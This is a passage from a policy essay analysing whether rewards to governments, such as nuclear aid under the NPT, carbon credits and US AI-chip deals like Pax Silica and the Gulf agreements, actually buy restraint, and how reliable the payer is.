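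Small payments to good performers can prevent this only if governments lose a lot by behaving badly. Suppose a careful government could drop its AI rules, wait, and then collect 40 for restoring them. If public anger and lost trust would amount to a loss of 38, it would gain only 2 by dropping the rules, so a reward of 5 for keeping them is enough. If the loss would be only 3, the payer would have to offer 37, and would do better to fix everyone's baseline at a date before it announced the programme.

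Paying for nothing can do more harm than wasting the payer's money, which is the only loss considered so far. Buyers used CDM credits to emit more themselves, so a worthless credit left total emissions higher than they would have been with no deal. A country with frontier developers would make the same mistake if it paid other governments for restraint and then used that restraint to justify relaxing its own rules.

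## What did offers of nuclear technology and aid attract?

Chinese factories that sold carbon credits became more efficient and then produced more, so the payments contributed to the activity they were meant to reduce. The same danger is more serious under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which offers governments help with nuclear technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons.

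Under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), members without nuclear weapons promise never to make or acquire them. They also accept *safeguards*, inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, members that can help others with civilian nuclear technology promise to do so. Countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

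Many governments thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was a bad deal. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. The nuclear powers still have their weapons, so civilian technology was the part of the deal that other members could realistically hope to receive.

### Who joined, and what moved them

Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco quickly ratified the treaty. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, says that such countries would probably have given up the weapons option for much less than the treaty offered. They were at peace with their neighbours, and signing gave them American fuel for research reactors. An offer made on the same terms to every country often attracts those that would have accepted less.

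Verdier models the decision as a local arms race. Let *z* be what a country loses if only its rival has nuclear weapons, *c* the cost of building its own, and *d* the penalty for staying outside the treaty. The country will join for a payment of at least *z* − *c* − *d*. Suppose *c* is 2 and *d* is 1. A country with a *z* of 3 joins without payment, one with a *z* of 8 needs 5, and one with a *z* of 20 needs 17. If the superpowers value each renunciation at 10, they will strike a private deal with the country that needs 5 and leave out the one that needs 17. Everyone in this model knows everyone else's costs, so the most threatened countries stay out because they would cost more than the superpowers are willing to pay.

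The private deals were mostly about security. The United States protected Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies, while the Soviet Union protected eastern Europe. South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium after the United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor and promised to keep American troops in the country.

Verdier tested the argument on the ratification dates of 157 countries. In any given year, a country with a long-running military rivalry was 41% less likely to ratify than a similar country without one. A superpower's defence guarantee made ratification 71% more likely, except in the Americas, where members of the regional defence pact were slow to join. A large increase in American aid (one standard deviation) raised the chance by only 4%, and this effect turned negative when Verdier also controlled for how democratic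 each country was. Guarantees therefore had a much stronger association with ratification than aid did, although part of the 71% may reflect how close countries already were to the superpowers that chose to protect them.

Several important countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in the 1990s. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991, Argentina followed in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The treaty offered them little more than before, but that was now enough because they had less to lose by complying. South Africa's regional wars were ending, and Argentina and Brazil had returned to civilian rule and begun inspecting each other's nuclear sites.

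### Why India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out

India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. (Neither has South Sudan, which became independent in 2011 and has no nuclear programme.)

India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb two years later. The treaty's cut-off date let China keep its weapons but would have required India to renounce nuclear weapons forever. Civilian technology could not make up for that, especially since India already had some. Canada had supplied a research reactor and the United States the heavy water to run it, both on India's promise of peaceful use. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974.

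Countries later had less to lose by staying out of the treaty. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with countries that do not accept full inspections. India got much of what the treaty offered while keeping its weapons. The exemption brought more of India's civilian reactors under inspection, but it also showed other governments that a large enough country could wait for better terms.

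Pakistan would not renounce nuclear weapons while India had the option of building them. The United States had some leverage through aid, but it needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, said the United States would set aside its objections to the nuclear programme "for the time being". Military aid continued until 1990, by which time Pakistan could build a bomb.

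Israel wanted protection from neighbours that rejected its existence, and the treaty did not provide it. It had built a reactor with French help and probably had a usable weapon before the treaty opened for signature. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor declare its weapons, and the United States stopped pressing it to sign. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a set of scholars' reviews, discusses whether such bargains count as successes. The bargains may have discouraged open arms races, but they also meant that Israel faced few consequences for staying out of the treaty.

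The treaty initially left countries an easier alternative to joining, because they could buy nuclear supplies for an individual plant by opening only that plant to inspection. Some help also continued through the IAEA, which has members that never joined the NPT. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), lists assistance that the agency gave between 1997 and 2007 to countries outside the treaty.

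### Did joining reduce weapons programmes?

More than 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons and nine now have them, according to *Durable institution under fire*. All three holdouts from the treaty built them. Among more than 180 non-nuclear members, Verdier names only four that pursued them in the late 1970s and 1980s: Libya, Iran, Iraq and North Korea. The treaty may have caused almost none of this difference between holdouts and members, since governments that wanted weapons had the most reason to stay out.

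Researchers who tried to account for this reached conflicting results. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a review of 13 statistical studies. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed selection directly. They applied to the NPT a method Lupu had developed, which relies on governments' decisions about other treaties. They found that NPT members were significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons than countries that were similarly willing to join but had not ratified.

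This is better evidence than the raw gap, but weapons programmes are rare, so reclassifying one or two can change the estimate. Nearly every country has joined, which leaves almost no non-members for comparison in recent decades. Decisions about other treaties may also be a poor measure of how threatened a government feels. CSIS asks whether statistics can identify the treaty's effect at all.

Undetected cheating would make the treaty look more effective than it was. Iraq employed seven thousand people on a secret weapons programme that outsiders missed for nearly a decade, although Iraq was a member and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared sites. The treaty also led exporters to restrict sales to non-members as well as members. If this slowed non-members' programmes, comparing them with members would understate the treaty's effect.

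### When the reward is also the means

Suppose a government gives up 2 a year by complying and receives technology worth 5 a year, so staying in the agreement is worth 3 a year. Leaving is initially worth only 1 a year because the government lacks the equipment and experience to do much on its own. But a tenth of the technology's value carries over to the restricted activity, so each delivery raises the annual value of leaving by 0.5. The table compares this with a payment twice as large, and with technology whose usefulness for the restricted activity falls by a quarter each year.

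| Deliveries so far | Value of leaving, 5 a year | Value of leaving, 10 a year | Value of leaving, 5 a year but fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 9 | 2.8 |
| *Value of staying* | *3* | *8* | *3* |

With the smaller payment, the government is better off leaving after five deliveries, which cost the payer 25 in total. Doubling the payment keeps the government in for only three more deliveries, raises the total cost to 80, and leaves the payer with a much more capable outsider. If the technology becomes less useful over time, the value of leaving approaches 3 but never reaches it, so the government stays.

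A reactor loses value slowly, and training in handling nuclear materials lasts a whole career. The NPT does not require a departing member to give anything back. Ford describes a joint 2008 proposal by the United States and South Korea that governments stop nuclear cooperation with any country that withdraws, and that the country return or destroy material it obtained as a member. A government already willing to leave might well refuse to give up the material, but losing future supplies would still make leaving less attractive.

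Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow looked for this effect in 2014, using records of IAEA technical assistance since 1972. Much of that assistance supports medicine, farming and other uses far removed from weapons. Brown and Kaplow separated out projects related to the fuel cycle, which includes making reactor fuel and handling it after use. Countries that received fuel-cycle help were significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons, by a margin large enough to matter in practice.

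One objection to the claim that nuclear aid causes weapons programmes is that a government planning a bomb would ask for fuel-cycle help first. The aid would then be a result of the plan, and refusing it might only send the government to another supplier. Even so, the most sensitive technology would be attracting the governments that most worried the country offering aid.

Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that power programmes make a country more capable of building weapons, but also draw attention to any secret weapons work and give the country more to lose from sanctions. Miller credits much of the resulting restraint to policies that governments adopted because they feared proliferation. Hymans (2011) goes further by arguing that civilian cooperation can hamper weapons programmes in developing countries. Cooperation gives scientists foreign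 contacts and other career options, so some of the people a bomb project needs may leave.

These arguments concern the whole effect of civilian nuclear power, whereas Brown and Kaplow's result concerns help with its most sensitive part, so both could be right. A payer can reward a country with electricity or fuel without giving it a plant that makes fuel. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary 2012) describes many proposals to guarantee fuel supplies to countries that do without such plants, but a government that wants independence from foreign suppliers will not value the guarantee very highly.

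### Deals with one government at a time

The United States also negotiated with individual governments whose weapons or programmes worried it. These deals largely avoided rewarding countries that had nothing to give up.

| Government | What it gave up | What it was promised | What arrived | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium production | Two power reactors, fuel oil, better relations | Most of the oil, often late; no finished reactor | Plutonium freeze held until 2002 |
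| Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, 1992–96 | Soviet warheads on their territory | Aid, compensation, respect for their borders | Money and fuel; Russia later invaded Ukraine | Yes, but Belarus now hosts Russian weapons |
| Libya, 2003 | Nuclear and chemical programmes | An end to isolation | Trade and diplomatic relations | Nuclear, yes; it hid some chemical weapons |

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, when the Soviet Union was offering it power reactors. In March 1993 it announced that it would withdraw, citing American and South Korean military exercises and the IAEA's demand for a special inspection (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, 2011). It suspended the withdrawal and, in October 1994, signed the Agreed Framework with the United States.

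Under this deal, North Korea shut down a small reactor and a plutonium plant at Yongbyon, stopped building two larger reactors, and let inspectors monitor the sites. In return, an international consortium would build two power reactors that were less suited to making weapons material, by a target date of 2003. The United States would arrange 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The consortium could deliver the key nuclear parts only after North Korea had satisfied the IAEA about its past nuclear work, so the most useful part of the reward would come late.

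Both sides had reason to complain. The US Congress was slow to fund the oil, and workers did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. North Korea meanwhile sought equipment to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. After American officials raised this in October 2002, the oil shipments stopped. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted Yongbyon, and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. It tested a bomb in 2006.

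The deal was still valuable. North Korea never finished its two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, after eight years of neglect. But it kept its nuclear staff and existing plutonium when it left the deal, and it had little reason to believe future American promises.

Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Belarus 81. Russia controlled the launch codes, and the warheads would have been expensive to maintain, so the three countries lost less by giving them up than one would expect from the numbers. Verdier nevertheless judges American mediation and money decisive in getting all three to join the NPT, and Bell and colleagues (2023) list Ukraine and Belarus among US policy successes.

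Ukraine bargained hardest and got the most. It received reactor fuel from Russia to compensate for the uranium in the warheads, and at least $175 million in American help with dismantling. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia also promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but did not commit to defend it. By the end of 1996 all three countries had sent their last warheads to Russia.

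Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine had already handed over the warheads for good in return for a promise to respect its borders. Western governments have since given Ukraine a great deal of military help, but a government considering a similar offer will notice that its own concession would be permanent, while the promise it received would have to be kept every year.

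Libya had been under sanctions for years when Muammar Gaddafi announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States removed the nuclear equipment, lifted most trade sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Much of the equipment was still in boxes, so Libya was trading away a nuclear programme that had produced very little. After the 2011 uprising, the new government found chemical weapons that Gaddafi had not declared.

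NATO's air campaign in 2011 helped the rebels overthrow and kill Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that Libya had been tricked into disarming and then attacked. It is doubtful that a half-assembled nuclear programme would have saved Gaddafi, since his own population had risen against him. But a government that has not yet joined will judge a new offer partly by what happened to the leaders who accepted earlier ones, and the government making the offer cannot easily promise how its successors will treat a state that has disarmed.

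### Did the superpowers simply enforce it?

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inducements explain only part of the treaty's success. In their account, most governments complied willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, and the United States and the Soviet Union coerced the rest. Neither superpower would have done this alone, because the other could have used the dispute to win over the country being pressured.

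Willing compliance and coercion depend on each other. Suppose 100 countries could build nuclear weapons, and the superpowers would need 10 units of resources to coerce each one but will commit no more than 60 in total. If 95 countries comply willingly, the superpowers can coerce the other five with 50 units. If only 80 comply, coercing the other 20 would take 200 units. The superpowers would give up, and some of the 80 would reconsider once their neighbours began building bombs.

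On this account, the offer of a civilian reactor does little to persuade a government to join unless that government also believes its rivals will stay unarmed. This fits Verdier's finding that rivalries and guarantees mattered far more than aid. It also fits the lull from 1977 to 1991, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet for thirteen years, exporters competed for sales and fewer countries joined the treaty. Verdier estimates that the yearly chance of ratifying was 131% higher after 1990. Exporters had tightened their controls by then, but the end of the Cold War had also settled several regional conflicts, so enforcement cannot explain the whole increase.

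Coe and Vaynman support their theory with records of how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply, and conclude that the regime greatly reduced proliferation. The historian Leopoldo Nuti replied in the review forum that the superpowers were less consistent than their theory implies. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, partly because a nuclear India could balance China. The United States tolerated Pakistan's programme for similar reasons. Nuti also thinks that the superpowers cooperated mainly because both had become vulnerable to nuclear attack and wanted to stabilise Europe, where the Soviet Union worried most about West Germany.

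The exceptions, India, Pakistan and Israel, are evidence against steady joint enforcement. But India and Pakistan built weapons while a superpower ignored their programs, which suggests that enforcement mattered. Israel is a weaker test because its program was so far advanced before the treaty existed.

Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland challenge the need for two enforcers more fundamentally in *A subtle call to greatness*. They argue that superpower rivalry gave holdouts room to escape pressure, and that American dominance after the Cold War strengthened enforcement. The improvement after 1990 is partly consistent with both accounts, because Russia could then offer holdouts little protection.

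Members remain unhappy with the bargain. After the treaty's review conferences failed in 2015 and 2022, the 2026 conference ended in deadlock over Iran, as Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*. In November, members still disagreed about disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, according to *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026). Yet only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, so members evidently do not need to like the terms to stay.

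### Reactors and chips

For the payer, the most important similarity between AI chips and reactors is that both can be used for permitted and restricted purposes. A government could run hospital software on donated chips for five years, learn to operate a large data centre, and then leave the agreement to train a frontier model.

Competition between suppliers is also a problem for both nuclear and AI agreements. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that without a cartel to regulate sales, more suppliers enter the market and compete for buyers. Until well into the 1960s, the superpowers saw advantages in helping selected clients with nuclear technology. They later colluded, and the AI equivalent would be a US–Chinese agreement to refuse chips and models to any government that broke the rules, including their own friends. Both countries' chip sales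 would make such an agreement difficult.

Ambiguity about purpose also has one advantage. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that governments caught with forbidden nuclear programmes back down more readily when they can deny having broken the rules. A government that trained an oversized model could call it a medical research project and shut it down without admitting a violation. But the excuse would also make the violation harder to prove.

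A reactor can run for 40 years or more, whereas chips are soon outdated. The boost that chips give to the outside option therefore fades, as in the last column of the example, provided that the departing government cannot buy new ones elsewhere. But trained staff and copied model weights do not wear out.

The provider can also keep the chips on its own territory and let the recipient use them over a network, which is impossible with a reactor. It could then cut off access within hours, so renewable access is a natural remedy. But the recipient might download the models it had trained before it left the agreement, and a government that has seen the United States abandon earlier commitments may insist on having the hardware at home.

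Chips are much easier to hide than reactors, and they can be used to cause harm sooner. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, about 320 chips could perform 10^24 operations, the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose, in 90 days. They would fit in a few dozen servers in an ordinary commercial building and draw less than half a megawatt. A frontier run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 chips and a conspicuous data centre to finish in the same time. If an AI agreement had the NPT's withdrawal clause, a government that expelled inspectors on the day it gave notice could finish training before its membership formally ended.

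## Who has taken up AI deals since 2025?

In its last days, the Biden administration made the first large offer of AI chips in return for rules. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let 18 close allies continue buying advanced chips almost freely and kept the ban on sales to countries such as China and Russia. The roughly 120 countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the Gulf states, would each get a quota of about 50,000 advanced chips over two years. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips would not count towards the quota.

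A middle-tier government could double its quota to 100,000 chips by signing an arrangement with the United States on export controls, technology security and clean energy. A company based in such a country could apply for a status that let it buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. To qualify, the company had to meet American standards for guarding the chips and report how it used them.

This design would probably have attracted more of the right governments than a flat payment does. A country that wanted 5,000 chips had no reason to sign because it had no use for a larger quota, while one that wanted 90,000 would gain 40,000 by signing. The offer was therefore worth most to governments planning large data centres. But in return they mainly had to keep chips and know-how away from China, and the terms had little to do with how they supervised AI developers on their own territory. The quota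 to be relaxed had also just been created by the same rule. Polish ministers complained that Poland, a NATO ally, had been put in the middle tier.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, so nobody found out who would have signed. Morrison Foerster describes a long period in which companies could not be sure which parts still applied. The Commerce Department did not formally remove most of the rule, including its controls on AI model weights, until November 2026. For those eighteen months, governments that wanted to bargain over chips did not know which restrictions they were bargaining over.

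### What the Gulf states promised and received

The Trump administration preferred to deal with one government at a time. During the president's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and most of the rest to American companies. Saudi Arabia had just launched an AI company, Humain, which agreed that week to buy 18,000 Nvidia chips.

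| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| What it promised | $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States over ten years; stronger safeguards against diversion of chips | $600 billion of investment, later raised to almost $1 trillion; protection of US technology |
| What it hoped for | Up to 500,000 chips a year | Chips for Humain |
| What US officials confirmed in November 2025 | Permission for G42 to buy up to 35,000 chips | Permission for Humain to buy up to 35,000 chips |

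The investment promises are the hardest part to verify. The UAE promised $140 billion a year, about a quarter of its GDP, and Saudi Arabia promised close to a full year of its GDP. Both countries' state funds were already large investors in the United States, so some of the money would have come anyway, and outsiders cannot tell how much.

The chips are easier to check, but a licence shows only how many a company may import, not how many arrived or who is using them. The Commerce Department's figure of 35,000 refers to Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent, and is about a third of the yearly number reported for G42. Microsoft separately disclosed that it had licences to ship the equivalent of 81,900 older Nvidia A100 chips to its own data centres in the UAE. The Commerce Department said that G42 and Humain had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but did not publish the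 detailed terms.

The clearest change in conduct came before these deals. G42 had used equipment from Huawei and held shares in Chinese technology companies. In 2023 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to the Gulf, and over the following months G42 said it would remove the Chinese equipment and sell the shares. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. The prospect of chips seems to have changed G42's ties with China, but not its conduct on AI safety. An evaluator who looked only at events from May 2025 onward would miss this change and might conclude that the United States had got nothing in return for its chips.

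### A declaration that costs almost nothing to sign

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is the largest of the new arrangements. It is meant to secure the supply chain behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to reduce members' dependence on countries it does not name, chiefly China. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists seven original signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25.

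Other totals differ mostly because they refer to different dates. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* gives a total of 15, which must predate the June 2026 summit. Ten joined in the week of that summit, according to the State Department list reported in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Simanjuntak (2026), a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, counts 24 by then. Italy became the 25th at the end of July, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry's *Italy joins the Pax Silica* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, which is the same 25 with Taiwan added. Taiwan endorsed the principles through a separate arrangement, so it is a partner but not a signatory.

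The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits governments to very little. They affirm shared beliefs about supply chains, encourage partnerships, and intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices. They also "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the technologies of the AI economy. The declaration contains no rule on how a government should supervise AI developers, no inspections, and no penalty for breaking a promise. In the joining condition, *c* is therefore close to zero for almost any government willing to displease China.

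The Lithuanian Government Chancellery's *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis*, a memo from August 2026, recommends that Lithuania join both Pax Silica and a US agreement on critical minerals. It lists the expected benefits as closer ties with the United States, more investment, and a better chance for Lithuania's laser industry to enter chip supply chains. Five ministries had agreed to the texts. The memo does not mention any laws Lithuania would have to change or costs it would bear.

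Signatories can also read the declaration in opposite ways. Simanjuntak notes that Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and urged countries to rely on partnership with the United States. But the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a contribution to its technological sovereignty, and links it to a new law meant to strengthen Europe's chip supply. The declaration can probably satisfy both sides because it requires little of either.

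A second text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, is looser still. At the June summit, 35 governments signed it, a figure that the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit* (2026) confirms. The signatories favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, which is the opposite of what anyone hoping to promote AI safety through side payments would want. The statement probably changes little in practice. Italy signed it, according to Decode39's *Italy joins AI Opportunity declaration at Pax Silica Summit*, but remains bound by the EU's AI Act.

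### What members got, and which ones were worth having

So far, the rewards for signing are modest. Focus Taiwan (2026) describes two programmes that Helberg presented in June. PaxPass would speed trusted cargo through customs, with $50 million of American aid, and Foundry School would train engineers and entrepreneurs with Stanford University. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) reports a proposed fund of $250 million and raises doubts about who will finance and monitor it. The fund would give each of the other 24 signatories about $10 million if divided equally. A one-year delay to a one-gigawatt data centre could cost more than $5 billion by the estimate described earlier, so a government with large AI plans cares far more about quick chip licences than about its share of such a fund.

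The Philippines got something more substantial when it joined in April 2026. Its commitment centres on a 4,000-acre industrial zone on Luzon, which Simanjuntak describes as the first AI-based hub under the initiative. The zone has also provoked opposition that signing alone did not. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that tens of thousands of Filipinos have demonstrated against the hub. Opponents object to foreign control of the country's minerals and land. A later Philippine government could well decide that the zone is not worth the trouble.

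It is fair to judge Pax Silica partly by its sponsors' own goal, which was to recruit the countries that make the AI supply chain work. They recruited many of them. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) lists members including the Netherlands, South Korea, the UAE, Qatar, and Japan, which supplies specialty chemicals. An agreement to restrict chips would need these supplier and host jurisdictions. Somebody could build such an agreement from Pax Silica, though nobody has yet asked its members to restrict anything on safety grounds.

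Bean regards the initiative as the best-placed grouping of its kind, but reports criticism that it is non-binding and unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico. Saudi Arabia, which has one of the largest chip deals, was also missing from The National's list in June.

Fewer members signed when they wrote a somewhat more specific text. On November 15, 2026, ten of them signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. A photo caption in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the text defines which technologies and infrastructure deserve protection and sets up five working groups. The declaration does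 not impose tariffs, trade bans or the legal duties of a treaty.

The EU and the Netherlands did not sign, which matters because protecting sensitive technology depends heavily on Dutch machines. It is unclear whether they refused, were still deciding or had not been invited. If the Netherlands refused a non-binding text, it is unlikely to sign a binding one.

### Why most of Southeast Asia stayed out

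Singapore and the Philippines were still the only Southeast Asian signatories of Pax Silica in mid-2026. Malaysia and Cambodia had instead signed trade agreements with the United States in October 2025, and Indonesia followed in February 2026. Simanjuntak argues that these deals give governments much the same investment and market access without requiring them to visibly side with the United States against China. In the terms used here, the United States had improved *u* for the countries it was trying to recruit, because they could stay out of Pax Silica and still get an American deal.

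The Philippines and Singapore joined for different reasons. Simanjuntak cites a 2026 regional survey in which 76.8% of Filipino respondents would choose the United States over China if forced to pick, so signing was politically easy. In Singapore, 66.3% would choose China, up from 47.1% a year earlier. But Singapore lets American forces use its air and naval bases, and it could sign a non-binding text without committing too firmly to either power. These surveys measure opinion rather than government policy, and the Singaporean government evidently did not follow the majority of respondents.

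Southeast Asian governments might do better by bargaining together, as China and India did before they joined the ozone treaty. They finished negotiating a regional agreement on digital trade in May 2026, which could give them common standards to bargain from. Simanjuntak doubts that joint bargaining will work. Several governments had already made their own deals with the United States, and the Philippines and Indonesia, whose critical minerals make them the most valuable members of a joint effort, also gain the most from negotiating separately.

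China is offering an alternative with fewer American conditions. In July 2025 its premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China presented largely as a way to help developing countries share in AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a broader Chinese ambition to build an alternative structure for AI governance. Countries can use China's cheap open-weight models without joining anything, but China has few advanced chips to spare. China is therefore a serious alternative for governments that want to use AI, but those that want to host large data centres still need the United States.

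China's official view of Pax Silica is hostile. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls it an exclusive "small circle" and argues that shutting China out will raise costs and deprive members' companies of markets. The argument about lost markets is at least partly right, and losing those markets is the main drawback of joining for a country like South Korea that sells chips to China. So far the declaration has not required anyone to give up those sales.

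### How reliable is the payer?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The withdrawal gave US partners a reason to doubt the government's offer of access to American technology. Simanjuntak reports that foreign users had no warning. India asked the United States for assurances that this would not happen again, and European leaders cited the episode as a reason to depend less on American models.

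A government that expects such interruptions will value access less. Suppose access to a leading model is worth 10 a year, but losing it after building public services on the model would cause a loss of 15. If the government puts the chance of losing access in any year at 20%, the offer is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5, or half what the payer thinks it is offering. The discount is larger for a government that plans to rely heavily on the model, and small for one that only wants to be seen taking part.

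Ten governments joined Pax Silica at the June summit even though the models were still unavailable. They may have expected the restrictions to end soon. It seems more likely that most of them did not join for the models, since the declaration promised no particular access and closer relations with the United States were worth having without it.

On the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, the Commerce Department announced a new licence requirement for chips sent to five possible havens, including Singapore. Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, therefore got the same treatment as Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which had stayed out. Its government is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

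Treating members and non-members alike can be defended. The department cited the risk that chips would be diverted from these countries, and signing a non-binding text does nothing to stop smugglers. If signing had been enough to win an exemption, every potential smuggling haven would have signed and changed nothing. But a payer that wants governments to accept real obligations has to show that members get something others do not, and here members got no better access to chips, the most valuable thing the payer controls.

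The rule exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter reports the sale, so US cloud companies can keep expanding in Malaysia while a Malaysian rival has to apply. This shifts chips towards companies that the US government can already regulate. It also gives the host government less to bargain with and less reason to feel that it is a partner.

Separate controls on data centres that serve Chinese companies apply worldwide above a threshold of 12 million units of processing performance. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, either in one data centre or across several that operate as one. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s could take about 38 days to reach the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose, although a current frontier run is far larger. Data centres that already provide more than the threshold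 to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so their owners could lose customers they had been counting on.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another body write one of the agency's rules. This is a practical problem for foreign governments because the State Department runs Pax Silica and the Commerce Department issues licences, but a promise from either may not bind whoever writes the next rule.

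### Would the exports have happened anyway?

The United States also promotes AI sales through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data services, models and applications for particular countries, and state the federal support they want. The department then chooses priority packages, which can receive diplomatic help and be considered for government loans and guarantees.

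Companies have an incentive to propose deals they would have made anyway. Google announced a $15 billion data-centre project in India in October 2025, and Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion there two months later. Humain placed its first order with Nvidia before the programme existed. None of these deals needed a federal package. If companies put similar projects into the programme, officials could announce billions of dollars in supported exports even though the programme had caused hardly any of them. The Clean Development Mechanism similarly approved Indian wind farms that would have been profitable without credits.

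This objection is stronger because a country that wants many advanced chips has little choice but to buy American ones. A subsidy for the sale may affect when the country buys, or which American company gets the order, but probably not whether its data centres run on American chips.

The programme's defenders can answer that this describes India and the Gulf, but not a poor country whose data-centre project no private bank will finance. In such a country, a loan guarantee might decide whether the project happens. Government lenders are also supposed to avoid replacing private money. Under its charter, for example, the US Export-Import Bank must supplement private capital and not compete with it. Chinese models, unlike Chinese chips, are a real alternative to American ones, so a package that bundles American models with chips could change which models a country uses.

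These are reasonable answers, but they support a much narrower programme than the one Trump ordered. Similar rules did not stop the carbon-credit board from approving unnecessary projects. The Commerce Department could learn more by tracking the packages it rejects. If most of those go ahead without support, the packages it approved probably did not need support either.

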